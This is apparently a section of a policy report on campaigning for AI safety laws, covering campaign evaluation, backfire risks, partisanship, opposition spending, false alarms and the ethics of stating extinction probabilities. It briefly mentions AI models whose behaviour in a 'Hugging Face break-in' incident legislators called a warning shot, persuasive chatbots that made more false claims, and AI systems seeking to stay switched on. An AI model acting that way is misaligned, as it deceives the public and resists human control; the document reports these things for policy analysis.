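To isolate a campaign's effect, researchers need a comparison group that got the same news but did not see the campaign. FLI came close to creating one by starting its advertisements in five states. An evaluator could subtract the change in opinion in other states from the change in those five, which would cancel out any effect of national news that was the same everywhere.

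However, FLI chose the states itself. All five held Senate elections in 2026, so their residents also saw more political advertising than people in many other states. Staggering a campaign and choosing at random which places go first would avoid this problem.

A campaign could pick 40 cities and divide them at random into four groups of ten. It would advertise only in the first group in the first month, add the second group in the second month, and so on until all 40 cities have the advertisements. Every month, a polling company would survey residents of all 40 about a specific rule, such as mandatory audits. The only drawback for the organisers is a slower rollout, since every city eventually gets the campaign.

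Suppose support for audits starts at 60% everywhere, and an incident like the Hugging Face break-in occurs during the second month. At the end of that month, support is 67% in cities that have had advertisements and 65% in cities still waiting for them. The campaign caused the 2-point difference, and the incident and other national events caused the 5-point rise in the waiting cities. The evaluators could also check whether the advertisements worked better after the incident than before it, so that campaigners would know whether to save money for the next incident.

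The main obstacle is the size of the surveys needed. By the usual formula, detecting a 2-point difference from a 60% base takes about 9,600 people in each of the two groups, and a 1-point difference takes about 38,400. The required numbers would be higher because people in the same city tend to resemble each other. Interviewing the same people before and after the campaign would reduce them. Online videos and news reports would also spread the message to cities still waiting for the campaign, making its effect look smaller than it was.

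Counting actions would be cheaper, would need no sample and would measure mobilisation directly. For example, a group such as ControlAI, which gives people tools for contacting lawmakers, could count the messages sent from each city.

### Whether opinion has helped to pass an AI law

There is little documentary evidence that public opinion decided any AI safety law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT and before any of the campaigns described here. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 even though advocates' polls had found majority support for it. He then asked a group of academics to advise on AI safety rules. Their report recommended publishing safety information, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. SB 53, which he signed a year after the veto, covers all three, and his office presented it as a response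 to the report.

Campaigners may still deserve some credit, because SB 1047 forced the governor to take a position and the next bill required less. But a few advocates and legislators would have had that influence by working on a bill, which does not depend on changing what most voters think.

California and New York passed their laws in 2025, before the break-in, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, too soon for the incident to have had much influence on its contents. But the incident has affected what legislators say since. In September, the lead lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state AI safety laws wrote to the leading AI companies, calling the models' behaviour a "warning shot" and urging the companies to coordinate on slowing down (New York State Assembly, 2026). Like Sanders in August, they based their case on incidents and did not cite polls.

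Letters like these are weak evidence that public opinion is irrelevant, because politicians prefer to say that they are acting on the facts and have little reason to mention polls they have seen. Staff memos or interviews with the legislators who cast the deciding votes would be better evidence, but researchers have not yet published a study of an AI law that uses them.

Public opinion clearly mattered in the data center measures, because voters decided them directly. About half of American states let citizens put a proposed law on the ballot, so a campaign could propose mandatory testing or audits this way. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns can persuade people in ballot measures, which makes this approach more promising. But opponents could use ballot measures too, and Leading the Future finished the midterms with just over $20 million unspent.

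## How campaigns backfire or lose to the other side

Most campaigns that fail leave opinion roughly where it was. Others lose support because their messages push people the wrong way or opponents reply with more money and a better argument. Campaigners for AI safety rules have particular reason to worry about losing support, because support for the most popular rules is already high and could fall much further than it could rise.

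### An anti-drug campaign that may have encouraged drug use

A boomerang effect occurs when a message moves people in the opposite direction to the one intended. The standard example is the US government's National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign, which cost nearly $1 billion between 1998 and 2004. *The Best Laid Plans* (Hornik and Jacobsohn, 2009) summarises the evaluation published by Hornik and colleagues. The campaign mainly aimed to stop 9- to 18-year-olds from starting to use drugs. Some advertisements taught ways to refuse drugs, some promoted alternatives such as sport, and others described the harm drugs do. The organisers bought enough advertising for the average young person to see about 2.5 advertisements a week.

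*Evaluation of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign* (Orwin, Cadell and colleagues, 2006) is based on home interviews with 8,117 young people, who were re-interviewed up to three times, ending in June 2004. Respondents heard the questions through headphones and answered on a laptop's touch screen, which was meant to help them answer honestly. The laptop also played recent advertisements, and respondents reported how often they remembered seeing or hearing them. Later interviews sometimes included an advertisement that had never been broadcast, to check how accurate these memories were.

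More than 94% of young people remembered at least one anti-drug message a month, but marijuana use was no lower in 2004 than in 2000. Young people who remembered more advertisements were no more opposed to drugs than those who remembered fewer.

The delayed results were worse. Among young people who had not used marijuana, those who remembered more advertisements at one interview had weaker anti-drug views at the next. Of those who saw fewer than four a month, 82.3% later said they would definitely avoid marijuana, compared with 78.4% of those who saw 12 or more. That 3.9-point gap is an SMD of about 0.1, which is about the size of a good policy message's usual effect, but in the wrong direction.

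The evidence that more of those exposed to the federal antidrug campaign went on to use marijuana is weaker. Drug Policy Facts' *No Significant Effects from Exposure to Federal Antidrug Media Campaign* quotes the government's auditors, who noted that exposure was linked to higher rates of starting marijuana use in one round of interviews. Over the whole period, the link appeared only in certain groups, such as girls, and could be due to chance.

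Nobody assigned the advertisements at random, either. The evaluators followed the same people over time and adjusted for their earlier answers, a better design than that of the South African sugar tax surveys. But a 13-year-old who is becoming curious about marijuana may pay more attention to advertisements about it. It is therefore fairly certain that the campaign did not help, and possible that it did harm.

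Hornik and Jacobsohn suggest that the advertisements made drug use look common, so viewers concluded that their classmates were using marijuana. This fits the finding by Orwin and colleagues that more exposure was followed by weaker anti-drug norms and a belief that more young people used the drug. Similarly, in a French survey, *Peer substance use overestimation among French university students*, students who remembered many cannabis campaigns were more likely to overestimate how many of their peers used it. The national campaign running at the time had the catchphrase "cannabis is a reality", which may have reinforced that impression. But the survey questioned students only once, so it can't show whether they saw the campaigns before they began overestimating cannabis use.

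In October 2002, early signs of failure led the American organisers to switch to advertisements about the harm marijuana does and to test every television advertisement before airing it. Orwin and colleagues still found no benefit for young people. A later version linked avoiding marijuana to teenagers' independence and ambitions. Drug War Facts' *Evaluation of Revamped Media Campaign* quotes researchers who found that young people who had seen more of this version were less likely to start using marijuana, though their study also relied on what people remembered.

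Messages about reckless AI companies could also backfire. Voters don't train frontier models, so they can't copy the behaviour, but people who hear that every company is cutting corners might decide that nobody can stop the race and see little point in a rule. Executives and governments could also speed up because they hear that their rivals are doing so. Nobody has tested either possibility.

The nearest evidence comes from tobacco, where the American "truth" campaign attacked cigarette companies for deceiving young people while the industry ran its own youth campaign, "Think. Don't Smoke". Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, found that young people who remembered "truth" were less likely to start smoking. Those who remembered the industry's campaign had stronger intentions to smoke soon, though they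 were no more likely to start. One of the researchers worked for the foundation behind "truth", and the study relied on what young people remembered. Still, the findings suggest that campaigners can attack companies without making what they do seem normal. AI campaigners could reduce that risk further by naming companies that do test their models properly, so that the others look like exceptions.

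### Do people dig in when challenged?

Many campaigners have heard of a "backfire effect", in which facts that contradict people's politics make them hold their beliefs more firmly. The idea comes largely from a 2010 paper by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. In their study, conservatives who read a correction stating that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it had them. According to Graph Paper Diaries' *5 Things You Should Know About the "Backfire Effect"*, the participants were 130 college students, about a quarter of them conservative.

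Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,100 people. No correction consistently strengthened the false belief, and most people moved at least somewhat towards the facts, whatever their politics. The Logic of Science's *Is the "backfire effect" real?* (2026) lists 15 studies that failed to find a backfire effect, including one co-authored by Nyhan. Campaigners therefore have little reason to fear that correcting a false claim about an AI bill will strengthen it.

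People still resist in milder ways. Wood and Porter told Poynter (2016) that people were especially happy to accept a correction that embarrassed the other side. Brodeur and colleagues' trial on AI and the environment also showed that people can accept a fact without changing their minds about a law.

Frightening messages also have a reputation for backfiring, and there is much more evidence about them. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples with 27,372 people. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by a standardised mean difference of 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). It found no circumstances in which such messages reliably backfired. However, the results varied far more than chance would explain, and quite a few individual studies found negative effects, so the positive average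 doesn't guarantee that a particular frightening advertisement will work.

The most useful part of the analysis for campaigners compares different kinds of message.

| Frightening message | SMD | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Told people that they could act or that acting would work | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Did not tell them this | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Asked for a single act, such as a vaccination | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
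| Asked for a repeated act, such as regular exercise | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
| Stressed how bad the danger is and that it could happen to you | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 |
| Stressed only how bad it is | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 |

Researchers call the reassurance in the first row an efficacy statement. In an influential earlier analysis from 2000, Kim Witte and Mike Allen concluded that frightening messages "work only when accompanied by" such statements. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages also work without efficacy statements, but about half as well.

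Witte and Allen found that more fear persuaded people more, but Tannenbaum and colleagues found no clear difference between high and moderate fear in the 21 samples where they could compare the two (−0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24). That interval is wide enough to include a sizeable effect in either direction.

*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) used stricter criteria and came closer to Witte and Allen's view of efficacy. It included only studies that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured what people did, which left six. In those, threat changed behaviour only when people also had good reason to think they could do something about it. The two analyses conflict less than they seem to, because most of the studies in the larger one measured what people thought or intended. A campaign that only needs to win favourable opinion can perhaps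 do without an efficacy statement, but a campaign to get people to write to their representatives probably can't.

Almost all of this research concerns dangers that people can reduce by themselves, such as by quitting smoking or wearing a helmet. Someone afraid of advanced AI must instead believe that a law can control the companies, that her letter could help pass it, and that other countries won't carry on regardless. An extinction warning that doesn't offer a bill to support gives her no reason to believe any of these things. It also depends on people accepting that the danger applies to them, which is where Hoes and Gilardi found extinction warnings weakest. Roniger's fear article had the same credibility problem.

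### When the parties take sides

Voters rarely study a technical policy themselves. If their party's leaders take a clear position, many voters adopt it, and support that was once bipartisan splits by party. A campaign can cause this split by recruiting politicians from only one party.

Votes in California suggest that environmental policy has become more partisan. Anderson, Marinescu and Shor (2019), in *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?*, describe earlier work which found that party allegiance was not an important influence on the state's votes about environmental rules from the 1970s to the 1990s. A later study of voting on California's cap-and-trade policy, which limits carbon emissions, found that it was. The votes were on different policies, so party politics may not explain the whole change, but surveys have also found a widening gap between the parties over climate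 policy.

Anderson and colleagues studied Washington State, which voted on taxing carbon in 2016 and 2018. They estimated how liberal each voting precinct was from its votes on other measures, such as gun control and the minimum wage. Those estimates alone explained about 90% of the differences between precincts in support for the tax. Signs of how much the tax would cost people, such as long commutes and large homes, explained little.

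The 2016 measure was meant to avoid that outcome. Its designers used the revenue to cut other taxes, hoping to attract conservatives. The 2018 measure spent the money on green projects instead. Compared with the 2018 measure, the 2016 one did only 0.7 points better in conservative precincts and 3.3 points worse in liberal ones. Once an issue has divided people politically, careful drafting seems to win back few people on the other side.

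The parties are not nearly that divided on AI, although the gap between them depends heavily on the question. All the polls in this table are from 2026.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support mandatory safety tests before release (June) | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| Put protecting the public first (May) | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| Put safety ahead of innovation (September) | 80% | 73% | 7 |
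| Want more regulation of AI (October) | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Want the US to coordinate with other countries (May) | about 60% | about 40% | about 20 |
| Approve of Donald Trump's handling of AI policy (September) | 4% | 40% | 36 |

The first row comes from the AI Policy Institute's poll, reported in Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026). The questions on protecting the public and on other countries come from Fox News (2026), and the question on more regulation comes from Navigator Research. The two September questions come from *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters.

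Democrats and Republicans agree about what should happen to AI models, but campaigners risk losing that agreement if the parties' disagreement about Trump spreads to the issue. In the September poll, 42% of Republicans had no opinion on how Trump was handling AI, and only 42% thought he put innovation ahead of safety. If he attacked a particular AI bill, many Republicans would be hearing his view for the first time.

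There are early signs that each party's views of AI are shifting. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic, which had publicly fallen out with the Trump administration, had a gap of only 1 point. In *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, Anderson and Bishop (2025) found that concern had fallen by 9 points among Republicans since 2023 and risen among Democrats, leaving the parties level. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the government to regulate AI effectively. That gap mostly reflects who was in the White House, and it could reverse after the next presidential election.

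Neither party has a clear advantage on AI yet. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a September 2026 New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small lead on handling the issue. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported an advantage for Democrats. In the spring, 22% of respondents in each party told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Trump, while 6% or 7% said the same about immigration.

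A worldwide halt is the proposal most likely to split the parties, because it depends on agreement with China. In a Politico poll, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were divided over slowing down if that meant falling behind, and Trump's voters in particular wanted to keep the lead (Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). However, when Change Research polled voters on the same trade-off in April, more Republicans still favoured regulation than opposed it (*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, 2026).

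A policy can survive after opinion on it splits by party, because a party that adopts an issue can pass laws where it governs. In their policy summary, Anderson and colleagues thought state legislatures controlled by Democrats were the best hope for a carbon tax. The same route could work for AI rules in some states, but it would make a federal law harder to pass and easier for the next administration to repeal.

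### When opponents advertise too

In public opinion research, a frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes one consideration stand out. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested what happens when frames compete. In one experiment, people read about a proposal to limit building around a city. Some read that it would protect open space, some that it would raise housing costs, and some read both. Each argument was persuasive alone, but together they roughly cancelled out. Repeating a weak argument did not help it beat a strong one, and a weak argument could even push people towards the other side when they read it alongside a strong opposing one.

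In a 2010 follow-up, Chong and Druckman separated the opposing messages by days or weeks. Most people then gave more weight to the message they had heard last, because the effect of the first had faded. Both campaigners and their opponents therefore do best to advertise close to a vote.

Something similar has happened outside the laboratory, in votes on ballot measures. In 2012 California voters rejected Proposition 29, which would have added $1 to the tax on a packet of cigarettes and spent the money on research into cancer and other diseases. Tobacco companies led a campaign against it that cost about $50 million (Associated Press, 2012). In 2018 Washington voters rejected a measure that would have charged large emitters $15 for each tonne of carbon dioxide. The oil industry paid for much of the campaign against it.

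| Measure | Polls | Voted yes | Spent in favour | Spent against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California cigarette tax, 2012 | 67% in March, 53% in mid-May | 49.8% | | about $50 million |
| Washington carbon fee, 2018 | 50% in early October | 43.4% | $16.4 million | $31.6 million |
| Washington carbon tax, 2016 | | 40.8% | $3.2 million | $1.4 million |

PPIC's *Drop in Support for Cigarette Tax, Most Back Term Limits Change* (2012) reports that support for California's Proposition 29 fell by 14 points among likely voters between March and May. Over the same period, support for raising cigarette taxes in general stayed at 63%. The opposition had persuaded some people that this measure was a bad version of an idea they still supported.

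The institute's president credited the opposition's money for the defeat of Prop 29. NBC Los Angeles called that a mistake, and the evidence is less clear than his explanation suggests. *LA Times-USC poll shows Prop 29 winning* (Glantz, 2012) reported another poll, published a week before the vote, that still had the measure ahead by 62% to 33%. If that poll was right, either most of the fall in support came in the last few days, or the people who voted in the June primary were unlike those who answered the poll. The opposition's spokeswoman said that voters had taken a closer look and seen the measure's flaws, according to *Supporters admit defeat on Prop. 29 tobacco tax* (Los Angeles Times, 2012). The measure lost by about 24,000 votes out of more than five million, so even a small influence could have decided the result.

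Crosscut's *Washington voters reject carbon fees for second time* (2018) describes an October poll in which 14% of voters were undecided. Even if all of them had voted no, the carbon fee measure would have tied. It finished more than 6 points below 50%, so unless the poll was wrong, some supporters changed their minds or stayed home while the opposition was increasing its advertising.

But spending cannot fully explain the defeat, because supporters outspent opponents by more than two to one in 2016 and lost by a wider margin. Anderson and colleagues tried to measure the campaigns' effect by surveying Americans online around election day in 2018. People in Washington were 20 points less likely to back the carbon fee than similar people in other states. There was no such gap on eleven other environmental policies. The two campaigns therefore seem to have greatly reduced support for the policy.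 In *It's Ideology, Stupid* (2019), Marinescu, Anderson and Shor say they cannot tell whether the "no" advertisements worked or voters just discovered that they disliked the tax. Their survey also predicted a 66% yes vote in Washington, 23 points too high, so its participants were unusually sympathetic to the fee.

These measures are well known because they lost, and other measures keep their early leads. They were also taxes, which voters pay directly, while an audit requirement falls on a few companies. But the polls on AI rules resemble the early polls on Proposition 29, because both measure support for an idea before anyone has attacked it. If support for mandatory safety testing started at 71% and fell 17 points, as support for the cigarette tax did between March and the vote, the measure would pass with 54%. With the same drop, a rule that started in the low sixties would fail.

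Opponents could attack an AI bill without defending AI, by saying that it would create a wasteful agency, shut out small companies, or help China. The committees that want lighter AI rules have more than enough money to run such a campaign. South Africa's drinks industry used a forecast of job losses in the same way, and the health campaign never answered it. Supporters could prepare by testing their bill, not just its goal, against the most damaging attacks opponents are likely to make.

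The same caution about specific proposals can help campaigners when they are opposing one, as in the data center votes of November 2026.

### Warnings that do not come true

A campaign that predicts disaster may lose credibility if the disaster does not happen. No published study has measured this for AI, so the best evidence comes from weather warnings, which forecasters issue often enough for researchers to count the false alarms.

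Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). After allowing for other differences between places, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share went with 12% to 29% more deaths, presumably because some people had stopped taking shelter. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found less of a problem with hurricanes. For *Crying Wolf* (1998), they surveyed people in the Carolinas after two storms in 1996 and found that an evacuation that had turned out to be unnecessary made little difference to whether people would leave the next time. Residents may forgive a false alarm more easily if they have seen the storm on the news and know it only just missed them.

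Most warnings about AI have no date. Nobody can prove a prediction of eventual extinction wrong, which protects the campaigner but also gives sceptics no reason to believe it. Forecasts with a date, such as mass unemployment within two years, are more persuasive now but do more harm to the campaigner's credibility if they fail. A failed forecast could also hurt campaigners who never made it, because few people can tell the organisations apart.

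Successful prevention can also look like a false alarm. One of Diffusion's participants brought up the Y2K computer problem. Programmers spent years and a great deal of money fixing it, and because they succeeded, many people remember the danger as imaginary. If AI safety rules prevent a disaster, then when the rules come up for renewal, their supporters will hear the same complaint that the danger was never real.

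## The ethics of campaigning on a disputed risk

Experts' estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe range from almost zero to near certainty, so campaigners who warn of one cannot appeal to the kind of agreement that exists about drink-driving. Nobody seriously disputes that drunk drivers kill people. Officials who advertise against drink-driving may argue about how shocking an advertisement should be, but they know its message is true.

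### How far experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people who work on or study machine learning, of whom 111 answered. Among respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, but 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents held both views. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 among AI safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among people in industry.

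The least worried respondents also knew least about AI safety research. Among all respondents, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek certain things, such as staying switched on. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, so campaigners cannot conclude from the survey that sceptics are unworried because they have not heard the argument. The survey also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that Field belonged to.

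Estimates of the probability vary even more. Kestin and Soares give the results of a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports an expert panel's forecasts from May and June 2026. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individuals' estimates, and Field adds one by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun.

| Who | Estimated chance | Of what |
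|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | 5% (median), 16.2% (average) | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is slow | 2% (median) | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, at some point before 2100 |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | 10% (median) | The same |
| Yann LeCun | Effectively zero | Existential catastrophe |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | "Doom", which people define differently |
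| Paul Christiano | 46% | "Doom" |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% | "Doom" |

These figures are not strictly comparable, since many of the individuals gave no time limit and meant different things by "doom". The experts are also unsure of their own answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty.

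The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to answer the 2023 survey because he thought many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that four differently worded questions produced similar medians, three of 5% and one of 10%. That answers the complaint about wording, but sceptics like Dietterich may still have been more likely to refuse. About 20,000 researchers were invited and 2,778, or 14%, took part.

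### What ethicists ask of campaigners

Most writers on health campaigns accept persuasion in principle. *The use of persuasion in public health communication* (2012) concludes that it is a problem in some circumstances but not in itself. In 2004 Nurit Guttman and Charles Salmon set out what can go wrong, and the NCCHPP, a Canadian public health centre, turned their discussion into questions for campaigners in *Guilt, Fear, Stigma and Knowledge Gaps* (2017). The questions cover whether a message exaggerates a risk or presents uncertain information as certain, whether it could frighten some people too much, whom it blames, and whether it asks people to do things they cannot do.

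AI campaigns largely avoid the problem of blame. An anti-smoking advertisement can make smokers feel guilty about an addiction, while an advertisement for mandatory audits blames companies, which can defend themselves. The questions about exaggeration and certainty are much harder for AI campaigners to answer well.

Caution can mislead people too. Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer (2014), in *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty*, discuss a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The report's figures for sea level rise were incomplete because scientists were unsure how fast the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica would break up, and some readers may have underestimated the danger as a result. The researchers propose five principles: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, openness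 about how scientists reached their conclusions, and a statement of how uncertain those conclusions are. They regard some of these as valuable in themselves and others as means to an end. Scientists may trade off the principles in the second group against one another.

The philosopher Stephen John, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, denies that scientists have any basic duty to be open or honest. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, sets out his reasoning. Most people cannot check scientific claims, so they rely on scientific institutions to apply good standards. But many people have a naive idea of how science works, and they may mistake ordinary scientific practice for misconduct or an admission of uncertainty for incompetence. A scientist who tells them everything may therefore lead them to reject a well-founded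 claim. John thinks a falsely precise figure can sometimes be justified if it leads people to a belief that the evidence supports. He calls this "well-leading", the benevolent counterpart of misleading. He proposes instead that scientists avoid "wishful speaking", or asserting something because it would be convenient if people accepted it.

Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, replies that well-leading fails as soon as anyone admits to it and requires an audience that already trusts the speaker. Figdor adds that people choose among competing sources, so honesty matters most for institutions that the public does not automatically trust. Advocacy groups are among these institutions.

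Even if John is right about climate science, AI campaigners can draw little support from his argument. He argues that a scientist may simplify to lead people to a conclusion that the scientific community has already established. AI researchers have established no such conclusion about extinction, so a campaigner who hides their disagreement is leading people to her own opinion.

### Whether to state a probability

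A number helps people judge how much a danger should matter to them. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* argues that expert knowledge has little practical value unless people know how sound it is. The Communication Initiative, a health communication network, considers alarming language without numbers a form of spin. In September 2026, Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. One reader could take "meaningful" to mean 1% and another 50%.

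However, Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that these estimates sound scientific but have no data behind them. Her article also shows how easily the details change in retelling. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade", but Shendruk restated this as a chance that AI will destroy us by 2030.

Campaigns can also leave out the conditions attached to a risk estimate. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave a 70% risk of extinction within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown (Klainerman, 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). A poster that said only "70%" would omit his assumption that nobody adopts the rules the campaign wants.

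Campaigners can also choose whichever true statement suits them. The 2023 survey supports both "the typical researcher says 5%" and "the average estimate is 16%", because a minority of very high answers pulls the average up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophic outcomes are a significant threat, but in one of the surveys it cites, only 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Field's survey supports a weaker claim, that most experts think researchers should be concerned.

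An accurate figure might even reassure people, since the American public's average estimate in the small AI Impacts survey was 24%, above the researchers' 16.2%. The public is less worried than experts about smaller disasters. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median expert said 62% and the median member of the public said 35%. A campaign that wanted to bring public opinion closer to expert opinion would therefore talk more about disasters of that size than about extinction.

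Campaigners can deal with most of these objections by giving a range and saying whose estimates it covers. The University of Essex's *Public trust in science undermined by UN risk language* (2025) reports a study of more than 4,000 UK residents, which found that the IPCC's wording of risks could make scientists seem divided. That impression is a drawback for climate change, but it would be accurate for AI, where experts are divided. In the pooled trials of policy messages, admitting uncertainty did not reduce support.

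### Leading with jobs and children

Messages about jobs and children did better than messages about extinction in the Seismic Foundation's test, so some campaigners want to focus on everyday harms to win rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks.

Members of a coalition can have different motives without being dishonest. A union may want audits to protect workers, a researcher may want them because she fears people will lose control of AI, and both can campaign for the same bill. A parent who supports safety testing because a chatbot harmed a teenager gets the protection she asked for, even if the campaigners also had other goals.

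Campaigning is harder to defend when campaigners conceal their main reason for supporting a rule. Brown (2024), in *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication*, objects to health messages that set out to persuade people while appearing only to inform them. A campaign that talks about children because that polls well, and omits extinction because it polls badly, is open to a similar charge. Moore draws a comparison with economics, where, according to Dani Rodrik, economists debate the drawbacks of trade agreements among themselves but leave them out of public debate, so as not to arm "the barbarians". When people learn of such a policy, they become suspicious of sound arguments too. Guttman (2017), in *Ethical Issues in Health Promotion and Communication Interventions*, also counts the use of children among the advertising techniques that raise ethical concerns.

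Whether it is fair to campaign for AI rules on child safety depends largely on the rule. Testing chatbots before release would protect teenagers and might also uncover dangerous abilities, so child safety is a good reason for it. A worldwide halt to advanced AI would be far out of proportion to the harm from chatbots, so a campaign that promoted a halt as child protection would be giving parents a reason that doesn't justify it. Groups with both aims could say so in one sentence, such as "We also want this law because we think future AI could escape human control." Nobody has tested how many supporters they would lose by saying this.

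### Frightening people

Fear is an appropriate response to a real danger, and an advertisement that frightens people about one may help them choose well. BioEdge quotes defenders of frightening health campaigns who argue that such campaigns can enhance people's freedom to make their own choices, as long as the messages do not deceive or exaggerate.

That condition is hard to meet for a disputed risk. A film about extinction shows it happening and cannot easily convey that the median researcher puts the chance at 5%. A caption could give the odds, but viewers will remember the pictures better. A film about an incident that has already happened, such as the Hugging Face break-in, avoids this problem.

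Guttman and Salmon's question about asking people to do things they cannot do also applies to AI campaigns. Frightening messages work better when they tell people that they can act. For both ethical and practical reasons, a campaign that frightens people about AI should therefore give them a bill to support.

### Hidden funders and persuasive chatbots

The case for keeping donors private is that an argument is no less sound because of who paid for it. An AI company's employee who gives to a group that criticises the company might also fear for her job. *Lying increases trust in science* argues that openness about bad news lowers trust, so a group that names an unpopular donor may lose people who would have agreed with its case. (The paper regards this as a reason to teach people how science works, despite its title.)

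Few viewers can check the claims in an advertisement about AI. Moore points out that people often rely on "trust proxies", such as journalists, elected representatives and campaign groups, to examine experts on their behalf. These proxies need to know who paid for a message, even if most viewers never look it up. A reasonable compromise is to publish the names of large donors, whose money could shape what a campaign says, and keep small donors' names private.

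Campaigns that use chatbots are harder for outsiders to scrutinize. Reporters can watch a television advertisement and challenge it, but a chatbot tells each voter something different in private. The most persuasive chatbots in the British trials also made more false claims. Campaigners for limits on AI who used chatbots would be relying on AI's ability to persuade people, which many of them fear.

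Still, a chatbot is affordable for small groups and can answer a particular voter's questions, which a 30-second advertisement cannot do. A campaign could keep these advantages while telling users who runs the chatbot and what the campaign wants them to support, publishing the chatbot's instructions, and letting outsiders audit a sample of conversations with users' permission.

An impartial chatbot might not give people an accurate picture either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports estimates by 241 models, with a median of 10% and the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. A voter who consulted several chatbots would find far more agreement than there is among human experts.

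### Whether to campaign before experts agree

Supporters of campaigning argue that waiting for agreement is itself a decision. Moore argues that if preventing the worst effects of sea level rise requires action now, waiting to see whether the experts were right defeats the purpose. Expert agreement may also come late for reasons unrelated to the evidence. According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), academic AI researchers became wary of predictions because their field had earned a bad reputation by overpromising. Even so, it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers would confidently say AI won't be able to do in the near future.

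Even low estimates of the risk imply large expected harm. Ten percent of the world's population is about 800 million people, so a 2% chance of losing that many is an expected loss of 16 million lives. A rule that removed a hundredth of that risk would save 160,000 lives on average. But if the rule let less careful developers take the lead and raised the risk by the same amount, it would cause that many more deaths on average. The size of the danger is a reason to care about AI rules, but it is not evidence that a particular rule would help.

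Opponents of alarm mainly fear that frightened legislators will pass the wrong law. Critics also argue that extinction warnings serve the companies that build AI. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct this argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. According to the argument, talk of extinction distracts from present harms, attracts investment by making AI look powerful, and lets executives dominate policy discussions.

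Swoboda and colleagues answer that there is no evidence the warnings caused the rise in investment, and that the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They also note that academics and civil society groups signed the 2023 extinction statement alongside executives. One of the paper's researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which advertises for AI rules, so readers may want to check these replies carefully. The industry's political spending gives the replies some support. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, has spent its money seeking lighter rules, which would be strange if warnings about AI reliably helped the companies behind it. The critics' worry is stronger for rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. California's SB 53 reduces that problem by applying only to large developers.

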